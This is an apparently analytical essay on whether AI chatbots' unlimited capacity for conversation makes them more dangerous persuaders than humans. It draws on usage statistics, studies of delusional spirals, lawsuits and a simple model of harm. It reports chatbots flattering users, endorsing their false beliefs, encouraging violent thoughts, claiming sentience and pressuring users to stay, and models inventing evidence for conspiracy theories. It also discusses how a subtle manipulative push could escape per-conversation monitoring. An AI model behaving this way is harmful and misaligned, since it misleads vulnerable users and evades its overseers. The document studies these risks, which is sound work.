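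Human leaders have found ways around the limits on their time. Dunbar argues that singing, dancing, laughing and eating together can bond several people at once, through the same brain chemistry as touch. Followers can also adore a leader who barely knows their names. So limited time restricts how many people a leader can attend to personally, but not how many can be devoted to him. Most of the personal attention in a large movement has to come from other members, as it did at the Unification Church's workshops.

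### A companion that never runs out of time

A chatbot can give every user the attention that a person keeps for the five people closest to them. ChatGPT was receiving 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, according to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2026). If reading and answering each one took a person a minute, it would take about three million people working 14 hours a day, seven days a week, to keep up.

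Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner that is available at any hour and can often remember earlier conversations. Replika, one of the best known, reported more than 40 million users in 2025. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 16 per cent of American adults had used AI for companionship and 52 per cent of American teenagers did so regularly.

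Such users can become attached to AI companions much as they do to people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) finds that companion use shows all four signs psychologists use to recognise attachment, such as a lasting wish to stay close. It also predicts from theory that these bonds will be unusually strong, because a companion can both comfort its users and seem to need their care. Researchers have so far tested this prediction only piecemeal. A 2026 survey described in *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) found that frequent users were more attached, and that attached users reported greater well-being but a less clear sense of who they were.

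It is hard to tell whether using AI companions makes people lonely, because lonely people have more reason to seek them out. A participant quoted in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". That person's loneliness may well have come before the AI use.

A randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab partly separated the two. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with open-ended, personal or impersonal topics. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also spent less time with other people. No group went without a chatbot, so the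 season could explain both changes.

People who talked to the chatbot for longer were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and dependent they were at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have led to both the extra use and the loneliness.

The trial also involved very little contact. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours in all. At that rate they would need more than six years to reach Hall's 200 hours, and the heaviest user, at almost 28 minutes a day, would need 14 months. The trial is therefore weak evidence, either way, about people who spend hours a day with a companion.

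### Shares, head counts and people who were already ill

In October 2025 OpenAI published its own estimates of how many users showed signs of serious trouble. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives them as shares of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week. Sam Altman had put that audience at 800 million earlier in the month, which gives these head counts:

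| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once. They also include false alarms. Suppose 560,000 users were in a psychotic or manic crisis and OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 of the others. It would then flag about 800,000 people by mistake, more than the real cases. OpenAI acknowledges the difficulty and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

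OpenAI's estimate of 560,000 covers anyone whose messages showed possible signs of a mental health emergency, whatever they were using ChatGPT for, though Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* describes them as people turning to the chatbot for mental health help. The estimate also doesn't show that ChatGPT made them ill. People with psychosis or suicidal thoughts use popular products too, and many would have been just as ill without a chatbot.

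The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that 3.7 million American adults, about 1.4 per cent, made a suicide plan in 2023. If each of them had been planning for five or six weeks, about 0.15 per cent of adults would have been planning in any given week. That matches OpenAI's figure, although OpenAI's users live all over the world and many people planning suicide would never tell a chatbot. OpenAI's figure alone is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT makes people suicidal.

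The same background could hide a lot of harm. At the worldwide suicide rate of about 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year, some 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide every year even if chatbots had no effect. If ChatGPT raised that risk by 1 per cent, it would cause 720 more deaths a year. More than 900 people died in 1978 at Jonestown in Guyana, where the sect leader Jim Jones led his followers into mass suicide and murder. Those deaths were plain to everyone, but 720 extra deaths spread across the world would be impossible to distinguish from ordinary yearly variation. So would 720 lives saved, if ChatGPT lowered the risk by 1 per cent. That is also possible, since a trial cited by Moore and colleagues found that a therapy chatbot eased depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list.

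Medical records give better evidence of cause, because a doctor has seen each patient. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. In 28 of them, about one in 7,700, the notes described a psychosis that a chatbot had made worse. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and set off new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy.

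Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 psychotic patients who had used AI harmlessly. Chatbots may therefore do the most damage early in an illness. Bergson and colleagues' rate of 0.013 per cent is hardly comparable with OpenAI's 0.07 per cent, although they say the two converge. Their rate covers psychiatric patients over more than three years and misses everyone whose doctor never asked about chatbots, whereas OpenAI's covers all users in one week.

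*The Parallel Consultation*, a review for psychiatrists, concludes that the published evidence is not enough to establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. That is a fair reading of the statistics, but what some of the chatbots wrote makes it harder to keep an entirely open mind.

### Agreement without an aim

Moore and colleagues collected the complete chat logs of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them, or whose families said so. The logs contain 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. A language model labelled each message, and its labels agreed with the researchers' labels about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

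More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages contained flattery or excessive agreement, and in about a fifth the chatbots presented themselves as sentient. When users wrote about violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship. These figures come from 19 of the worst cases, many of them from a support group, so they do not describe ordinary use.

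In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that were not their own, or act against their values. They found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048 per cent, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. At these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with a severe risk and 48,000 with signs of an adopted belief every day, although one person in a long crisis could account for many of them.

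Most often the AI endorsed a false belief that the user had brought to the conversation, such as that colleagues were conspiring against them or that they were called to be a prophet. It seldom made up the belief itself. The user then built on the endorsement. Some users called the AI "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. They behaved like followers of a cult, though nobody had set out to recruit them.

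Sycophancy can mislead even a careful thinker. Suppose a woman believes there is a one in five chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that her colleagues are spying on her. She asks a chatbot about five incidents, and each time it agrees that the incident looks suspicious. If she treats each reply as twice as likely when she is right as when she is wrong, the odds double five times to 32 to 4, and she becomes 89 per cent sure. Her reasoning would be sound if an impartial judge had given the answers, but the chatbot would have agreed whether or not she was right, so its replies are not evidence.

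*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates this process with a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Such a user could still spiral into near-certainty about something false, even when the chatbot stated only truths and chose which ones to mention, and even when the user knew that it might be flattering them. The paper also reports that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals, and that serious cases had been linked to at least 14 deaths.

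None of this requires the chatbot to want anything. Developers train models partly on users' ratings, and people like to be agreed with. In Sharma and colleagues' data, users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations that put their judgment at risk. Training on such ratings can make a model flatter users even if nobody intended it, as OpenAI found with a ChatGPT update in April 2025.

A system pursuing an aim would instead raise the subject itself, return to it when the user had moved on, and resist attempts to leave. Some companion apps already do something like this to keep their users. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), people described companions that claimed to have needs and made users feel responsible for meeting them. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. When another user complained of being tired of studying, their companion turned the conversation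 to its own feelings.

The company could intend this behaviour, since it earns more from users who stay. The behaviour could also be a by-product of training on engagement, or an imitation of possessive lovers in fiction. Interviews with users cannot show which explanation is right. In these accounts, the AI pressed users to continue the relationship, not to adopt any belief or take any action beyond it.

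### What the lawsuits allege

Most of the lawsuits against OpenAI concern the same kind of harm to individual users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general announced on 14 October 2026, along with five by private plaintiffs. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, filed three suits that month, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.

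These complaints set out one side's account and do not settle whether a chatbot caused a death. The three suits by Tech Justice Law accuse OpenAI of negligence, which requires proof of carelessness but not of intent to harm.

In one case, a woman is suing over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Even if every allegation is true, this was one man's attack and not part of a larger plan.

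### Scattered harm and coordinated harm

Harm is scattered when a system damages many people separately and in different directions, and coordinated when it moves many people towards the same end, such as attacking one target, obeying one leader or distrusting one institution. Scattered harm can kill as many people, but it does not produce a group that acts together, as the worst human persuaders did. A catastrophe through persuasion would probably need such a group.

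The delusions in Moore and colleagues' logs differed from user to user. One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die, and later died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Another tried to found a church that would unite the world's religions. Sharma and colleagues found the same variety among users who felt persecuted, whose supposed enemies included relatives, coworkers, criminals and intelligence agencies. Sycophancy produces this variety because it amplifies whatever each person brings to the conversation.

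The nearest thing to a common theme is the chatbot itself, which users in several of the logs came to believe was conscious. One user asked it for a text that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards, then pasted that text into new conversations. The simplest explanation, both here and for the users who protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, is that people become fond of a chatbot and try to keep it.

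None of these studies or lawsuits shows a chatbot steering many users towards one end. This offers some reassurance about current systems, because Sharma and colleagues grouped similar conversations together and would probably have noticed if Claude were pushing a large cluster of users the same way. They would have been less likely to notice a slight push, because their method rates each conversation separately. It would miss a nudge too small to look harmful in any one conversation, even if the nudge appeared in millions.

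However, the conditions for coordinated harm are partly in place. If OpenAI's estimate is roughly right, about 1.2 million people a week show signs of unusual attachment to ChatGPT. Chen and colleagues expected a national advert to bring about as many people into a single political conversation each, but these people come back without an advert. Kalla's eight weeks of covert persuasion barely changed ordinary users' views, but nobody has tested it on people who ask a chatbot's permission before they act. Whoever controls the model could try it on all of them in the same week, and only the company would have the records needed to compare what the model told each person.

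## When removing a limit shifts the range of harm and when it breaks the comparison

How much a persuader gains from unlimited time depends on which other limits remain. A small model makes this exact:

Harm = E × p × h

E is the number of people a persuader engages in conversation, p is the probability that one of them yields, and h is the harm that each person who yields goes on to do. E cannot exceed the persuader's capacity (C), the number of people willing to take part (A, for audience) or the number that gatekeepers let through (G). Gatekeepers are whoever can keep a persuader away from a listener, such as phone companies, social media platforms and the police. So E is the smallest of the three:

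E = min(C, A, G)

A restaurant works the same way. If it has 200 seats and 60 people want dinner, but its only cook can make 40 meals, it serves 40 people. A second cook raises that to 60, and a third adds nothing.

### The same AI through two channels

Suppose a million instances of an AI model text 10 million strangers. At the rates one midterm campaign reported, 1.7 per cent would reply and 10 to 20 per cent of those would stay for a long conversation, or 17,000 to 34,000 people. A human who talked for 14 hours a day, half an hour at a time, would hold 10,220 conversations a year. The AI would therefore engage 1.7 to 3.3 times as many people as one human could in a year, although its capacity is 1.7 million times as large.

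The size of the lead depends partly on how one counts. The people who stayed in that campaign talked for an hour or more, and at an hour each the human would need 3.3 to 6.7 years to match the AI. The lead would also be larger at the 5 to 10 per cent response rate that the texting company Vector Political reports. According to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, 10 to 20 per cent of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. That would be 50,000 to 200,000 people out of 10 million, or 5 to 20 years of the human's conversations. Even that lead is tiny compared with the difference in capacity.

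People who open a chatbot themselves are a much larger audience. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an AI-marketing company's estimate that chatbots get 650,000 questions about politics every week. That is fewer than one for every thousand weekly ChatGPT users, but it comes to 34 million a year, which the human would need about 3,300 years to answer. An operator who could use any subject, not only politics, would have all 800 million weekly users as an audience.

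The last column of the table assumes, as before, that one person in 100,000 would yield to a call to violence.

| Persuader | Capacity (conversations a year) | Willing audience | People engaged | People who yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human texting 10 million strangers | 10,220 | 17,000–34,000 | 10,220 | 0.1 |
| A million AI instances texting the same strangers | 17.5 billion | 17,000–34,000 | 17,000–34,000 | 0.2–0.3 |
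| The same instances answering a year of political questions | 17.5 billion | 34 million | 34 million | 340 |
| The same instances talking to ChatGPT's weekly users about anything | 17.5 billion | 800 million | 800 million | 8,000 |

Capacity is the same in the last three rows, so the differences between them come entirely from the audience. The table leaves out gatekeepers, though, and the company that runs a chatbot is a very strict one. For most outsiders, G is close to zero in the last two rows. G does not limit the company itself, or a model that manipulates its users without the company noticing.

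The model also leaves out the effects the three limits have on one another. In Herley's account of fraud, cheaper conversations make it worthwhile to pursue people who would not have been worth a human's time, so a gain in capacity enlarges the useful audience. Fame also enlarges a preacher's audience. The minimum is therefore a fair guide to a single campaign, but it is less reliable for a persuader who has years to build a following.

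### Bigger harms and heavier tails

The model gives an average, but the yardstick argument depends on the worst case. Researchers often describe rare, severe events with a power law. The chance that an event is at least x times as large as the smallest one they count is

P = x^(−a)

where a is the exponent. With an exponent of 1, one event in 10 is at least 10 times the minimum and one in 1,000 is at least 1,000 times the minimum. The smaller the exponent, the heavier the tail.

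Suppose that AI makes every persuader's harm three times as large. If the chance of harm exceeding a high threshold x was x^(−a), it becomes (x/3)^(−a), which is 3^a times as large. When a is 1, the chance triples for any high threshold, whether that is a hundred deaths or a hundred thousand. A developer who knew the factor could correct the record of past harms by multiplying each one by it.

Lowering the exponent, by contrast, raises the chance of larger harms by a larger factor. Lowering it from 1.5 to 1 makes a harm at least 1,000 times the minimum about 32 times as likely (1,000^0.5).

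| Harm at least this large | Exponent 1.5 | Exponent 1.5, scale tripled | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the minimum | 1 in 32 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000 times the minimum | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 6,100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 times the minimum | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 190 million | 1 in 1 million |

The lower exponent roughly triples the chance of a harm 10 times the minimum, but it multiplies the chance of one a million times the minimum by a thousand. Someone who watched only the common, small harms would therefore think the tripled scale was the greater danger, and years of data on ordinary cases might give little warning of the largest harms.

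Nobody has measured an exponent for harm done by persuasion, but there is one for terrorism. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) covers attacks worldwide since 1968. Among the 547 that killed at least 12 people, deaths followed a power law with an exponent of 1.38. (The paper reports 2.38, which describes the chance of an exact number of deaths, while 1.38 describes the chance of at least that many.) The deadliest attack, on New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749 people. With this exponent, there is roughly a one in four chance that a record of this length would include at least one attack that deadly.

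The attack fits the pattern of the smaller ones, even though it looked unprecedented. Clauset and colleagues note that the pattern held through the fall of communism, the end of particular terrorist groups and new technology, which is evidence that a new technology doesn't always break the comparison with the past. The attack also shows that the largest event on record is a poor guide to how large attacks can get. Most histories with the same exponent would have had a smaller worst attack, and anyone who used that attack as a ceiling would have set it too low.

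Exponents are also hard to estimate. Clauset and colleagues cite research on wars that implies an exponent of about 1, while Sornette's *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) reproduces an estimate of about 0.4 from data that measure a war's size differently. A war at least 1,000 times the minimum size is about 63 times as likely under the lower exponent as under the higher one.

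Uncertainty about the exponent matters little for a small shift but can greatly change the estimate for a large one. Suppose a human persuader has a one in a million chance of causing harm above some terrible threshold, and an AI that answers political questions does 3,300 times as much harm because it engages 3,300 times as many people. The AI's chance of passing that threshold is about one in 300 if the exponent is 1, and about one in 14 if it is the exponent for terrorism. In principle the human record still guides the estimate, but it no longer gives much reassurance.

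### Harm that feeds on itself

Sornette thinks that some extreme events do not belong to the power law that smaller events follow, and calls them dragon-kings. A composite material under constant stress cracks many times before it breaks, and the energies of these small cracks follow a power law. The final rupture releases many times more energy than the largest crack before it. You could not predict the size of the rupture from a record of ten thousand cracks, because in the rupture each crack sets off the next.

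His example from finance shows how ordinary statistics can underestimate the frequency of such events. The Nasdaq share index falls 10 per cent in a day about once in four years, or roughly one trading day in 1,000. If daily falls were independent, the chance of three in a row would be one in a billion, or about once in 4 million years. Many crashes of that size have happened within decades, because a large fall makes another one more likely.

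*Dragon-kings* (2012) attributes these events to amplifying mechanisms that need not be fully active in other events. But they are hard to tell apart from ordinary large events, and *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) calls the evidence inconclusive in several cases, including earthquakes. Clauset and colleagues would not call the September 11 attack a dragon-king. When there are only a few extreme cases, looking for an amplifying mechanism is more useful than looking for a gap in the data.

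Recruitment may be one place where removing a limit on persuasion breaks the comparison. Suppose each convert brings in r further converts on average. If r is below 1, one convert leads to 1/(1 − r) converts in total, counting the first, which is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. Once r reaches 1, each generation of converts is at least as large as the last, and growth stops only when the audience runs out.

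Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that the radio station RTLM added 6,000 militia participants directly in Rwanda and another 16,000 through neighbouring villages. If each participant drew in r others on average, r was about 0.73. Had r been 0.9, the same 6,000 would have led to a total of 60,000. An AI that only found more first converts would raise the total in proportion. An AI that also coached each convert to win over friends could raise r, and when r is near 1, a small rise in it matters more than a large increase in the number of conversations. So far, AI seems to recruit people one at a time, and the users in the published cases of delusion mostly became more isolated.

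### Copies share their mistakes

The human record consists mostly of people who chose their own words. One preacher's obsession had little to do with another's, so their excesses partly cancelled out across a population. Copies of a model lack that variety, and a formula shows how much this matters. If N persuaders each vary by an amount σ, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

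σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / N)

The second term shrinks as N grows, but the first does not. The average of a million independent persuaders (ρ = 0) typically differs from its expected value by σ/1,000. If ρ is only 0.01, it differs by about σ/10, 100 times as much.

Suppose a million AI instances each hold one conversation a day, and on average one conversation in 1,000 leads to harm. If the instances err independently, there are about 1,000 harmful conversations a day, with a standard deviation of about 32. Now suppose instead that a shared fault makes 11,000 conversations harmful on one day in eleven, and the other ten days have none. The average is still 1,000 a day, and ρ, the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations on the same day, is only 0.01. Yet independent instances would practically never have a day with 11,000 harmful conversations.

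Ross, So and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to AI traders in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and measured the variance in the models' decisions that the gap between an asset's price and its true value did not explain. This variance was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models could not bring it below 0.010. More capable models agreed with one another more, and it made no clear difference whether the same company had built them.

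In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, agreement among traders helped as long as they had good information. Prices followed the asset's true value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then showed every AI trader the same false commentary, which said the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only AI traders in the market, the pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. Ross and colleagues leave open whether anything similar happens outside finance, but a shared source of false information is easy to imagine in persuasion.

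*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) measured the similarity of answers from 23 models in 13 languages, using a score on which 1 is a perfect match. Answers from the same model scored 0.857 on average, answers from different models 0.750, and answers from different people 0.657. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models sometimes gave word-for-word identical passages in reply to open-ended questions.

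Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the 2025 study compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, when any two answers to the same question will resemble each other. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, and changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers. The multilingual study partly avoids this problem because its human participants answered the same prompts as the models. But similarity scores don't measure the correlation between harms, so none of these numbers can stand in for ρ.

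Correlation can also help the public, because if a model reliably refuses to manipulate people, every copy of it does too. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine the worry about using the same algorithm for every decision of a given kind, and warn against settling the question by analogy with a single crop that fails everywhere at once. They discuss decisions about people, not persuasion, but they are right that sameness is not bad in itself.

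Human movements are somewhat correlated too. A million canvassers reading from one script share its mistakes, and RTLM's listeners all heard the same incitement. So correlation makes AI more like a movement than a lone persuader, which supports the organisations argument. But a movement's organisers still have to get a new script to a million people and persuade them to use it.

### Five days in April 2025

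An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 shows how fast a shared change can spread among copies of an AI model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back before paying ones, and that ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time.

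No human organisation has changed how it talks to so many people within two days, or reversed such a change within one. If the update had led one in 100,000 of its 500 million users to do something seriously harmful before OpenAI withdrew it, that would have been 5,000 people. There is no evidence that this happened, and OpenAI has not published an estimate.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem for reasons that would also apply to a manipulative model. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The new version did well on standard tests, and a small trial group of users liked it. Some expert testers said it felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. A model that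 manipulated people by pleasing them would probably do well with a trial group too.

The company caught the update quickly because the flattery was obvious. A slight push towards one opinion, with no change in tone, could go unnoticed for much longer.

The update made every copy more agreeable at once, but the harm it risked was scattered because users brought different beliefs. In the model's terms, it probably raised p for each user's own bad idea and left h unchanged. A change that pushed every user towards the same act would be just as quick to release and could also raise h.

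### What holds AI persuaders back

Computing costs limit how many conversations a paying persuader can hold. Chen and colleagues spent about five cents on the AI's side of each short conversation. At that price, a million instances working round the clock would cost $2.4 million a day, or nearly $900 million a year, but the texting campaign with 34,000 conversations would cost only $1,700. Cost therefore does little to stop a persuader whose audience is small. A fanatic with $10,000 could buy 200,000 conversations, about as many as the tireless human holds in 20 years. Swindlers can pay for more out of their takings, but someone who wants to cause deaths has no such income.

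Hackenburg and colleagues expect stricter account checks, which would lower G for outsiders. Lawmakers have mostly asked for disclosure instead. According to NPR, campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. Disclosure is a weak restraint, because research has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

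Correlation between AI copies hurts the operator as well as the public. Suppose an investigator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of recognising each fake account. If a thousand people each run an account in their own way, the investigator will catch about one of them. If a thousand copies share a telltale habit, the investigator has a 63 per cent chance of noticing it in at least one, and can then search for the rest. An operator can make the copies write differently, as Schroeder and colleagues expect, but *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that agents built on the same model can all fail on the same inputs, so a trick question that exposes one copy may expose them all.

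A company that hosts a model can read its conversations and shut off every copy, though not once the weights are public. These powers work well against customers who misuse the model, but they don't protect anyone from the company's own decisions. If the model itself manipulates users, they help only if staff recognise the manipulation in the records.

Refusal is the least dependable of these restraints, because it varies so much between models. In their conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues told four leading models to argue for a conspiracy theory and allowed them to invent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to do so in 21 per cent of its conversations and usually argued against the theory instead. The models from Google, xAI and Anthropic tried in 88 to 97 per cent.

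### Rival persuaders

Persuaders are most dangerous when nobody argues against them. Hitler's speeches made a measurable difference only in the run-off of April 1932, when Hindenburg was silent, and radio helped the Nazis only after they had driven their opponents off the air. If AI lets both sides hold unlimited conversations with voters, the effects of the extra conversations might largely cancel out.

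Costello and colleagues found that one AI can reverse another's effect on people's beliefs. In their first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points out of 100. A second conversation, in which an AI corrected the false claims, lowered it by 19.2 points, leaving people less convinced of the theory than they were at the start. Corrections also worked after the standard model had misled people.

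Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut its power to mislead by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, and left its power to correct almost unchanged. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model started by collecting facts and ended up arguing against the theory. It could still mislead some people with true statements chosen to give a false impression.

But the correction had advantages that a rival persuader would lack. The researchers delivered it immediately, to people who were already taking part, and told them that the first AI had misled them. Outside the experiment, a corrector's reach, like the persuader's, is limited by the smallest of its capacity, its audience and what gatekeepers allow. If corrections worked as well as in the experiment, they would have to reach about 71 per cent of the misled people (13.6 divided by 19.2) to bring average belief back to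 where it started. If a corrector texted those people and 1.7 per cent took part, average belief would fall by 0.3 points.

Correcting false beliefs quickly may help. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, applied the method to theories about events that were still developing, before people had settled on an explanation. Corrections would help even more if they came from the chatbot people already use, but this would not protect people if the same chatbot had misled them.

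Rival AIs might not be very independent, either. Hackenburg and colleagues note that when both sides of a contest rely on the same few models, influence could pass to the companies that decide which positions those models will argue for. Ross and colleagues found that capable models tend to agree regardless of who built them. Two AIs that share a mistake won't correct it in each other, and the people who use them may take the agreement as confirmation.

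### Telling a shift from a break

Removing the limit on time produces a tail shift if it adds more conversations of a familiar kind that succeed or fail independently. E rises while p and h stay about the same, so a developer can scale up the human record by the same factor as E. Automated fraud fits this description because criminals tell the same lies to more people, and one victim's loss doesn't increase the next one's. Flattery that worsens scattered delusions also fits, even though it could harm a very large number of people. Political texting by outsiders is a small shift at most, because the audience and the gatekeepers still limit it.

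The comparison breaks if p or h rises with E, so that each conversation makes the others more dangerous. That would happen if thousands of personas faked a consensus that convinced people, if AI increased recruitment until each convert brought in at least one more, or if the people who yielded began to act together. None of these appears in the record of lone persuaders, but movements have done some of them, so their history still offers some guidance.

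A single decision that turned all of a popular chatbot's conversations towards one harmful end would break the comparison in a different way, because no lone persuader or movement has ever been able to make such a decision. It would require a large audience that already trusted the chatbot, no gatekeeper willing and able to object, an aim shared by all the copies, and enough time before anyone noticed. The April 2025 update had the audience and, for a few days, no effective gatekeeper, since OpenAI had approved it. But its copies had no common aim, and its flattery was too obvious to go unnoticed for long.
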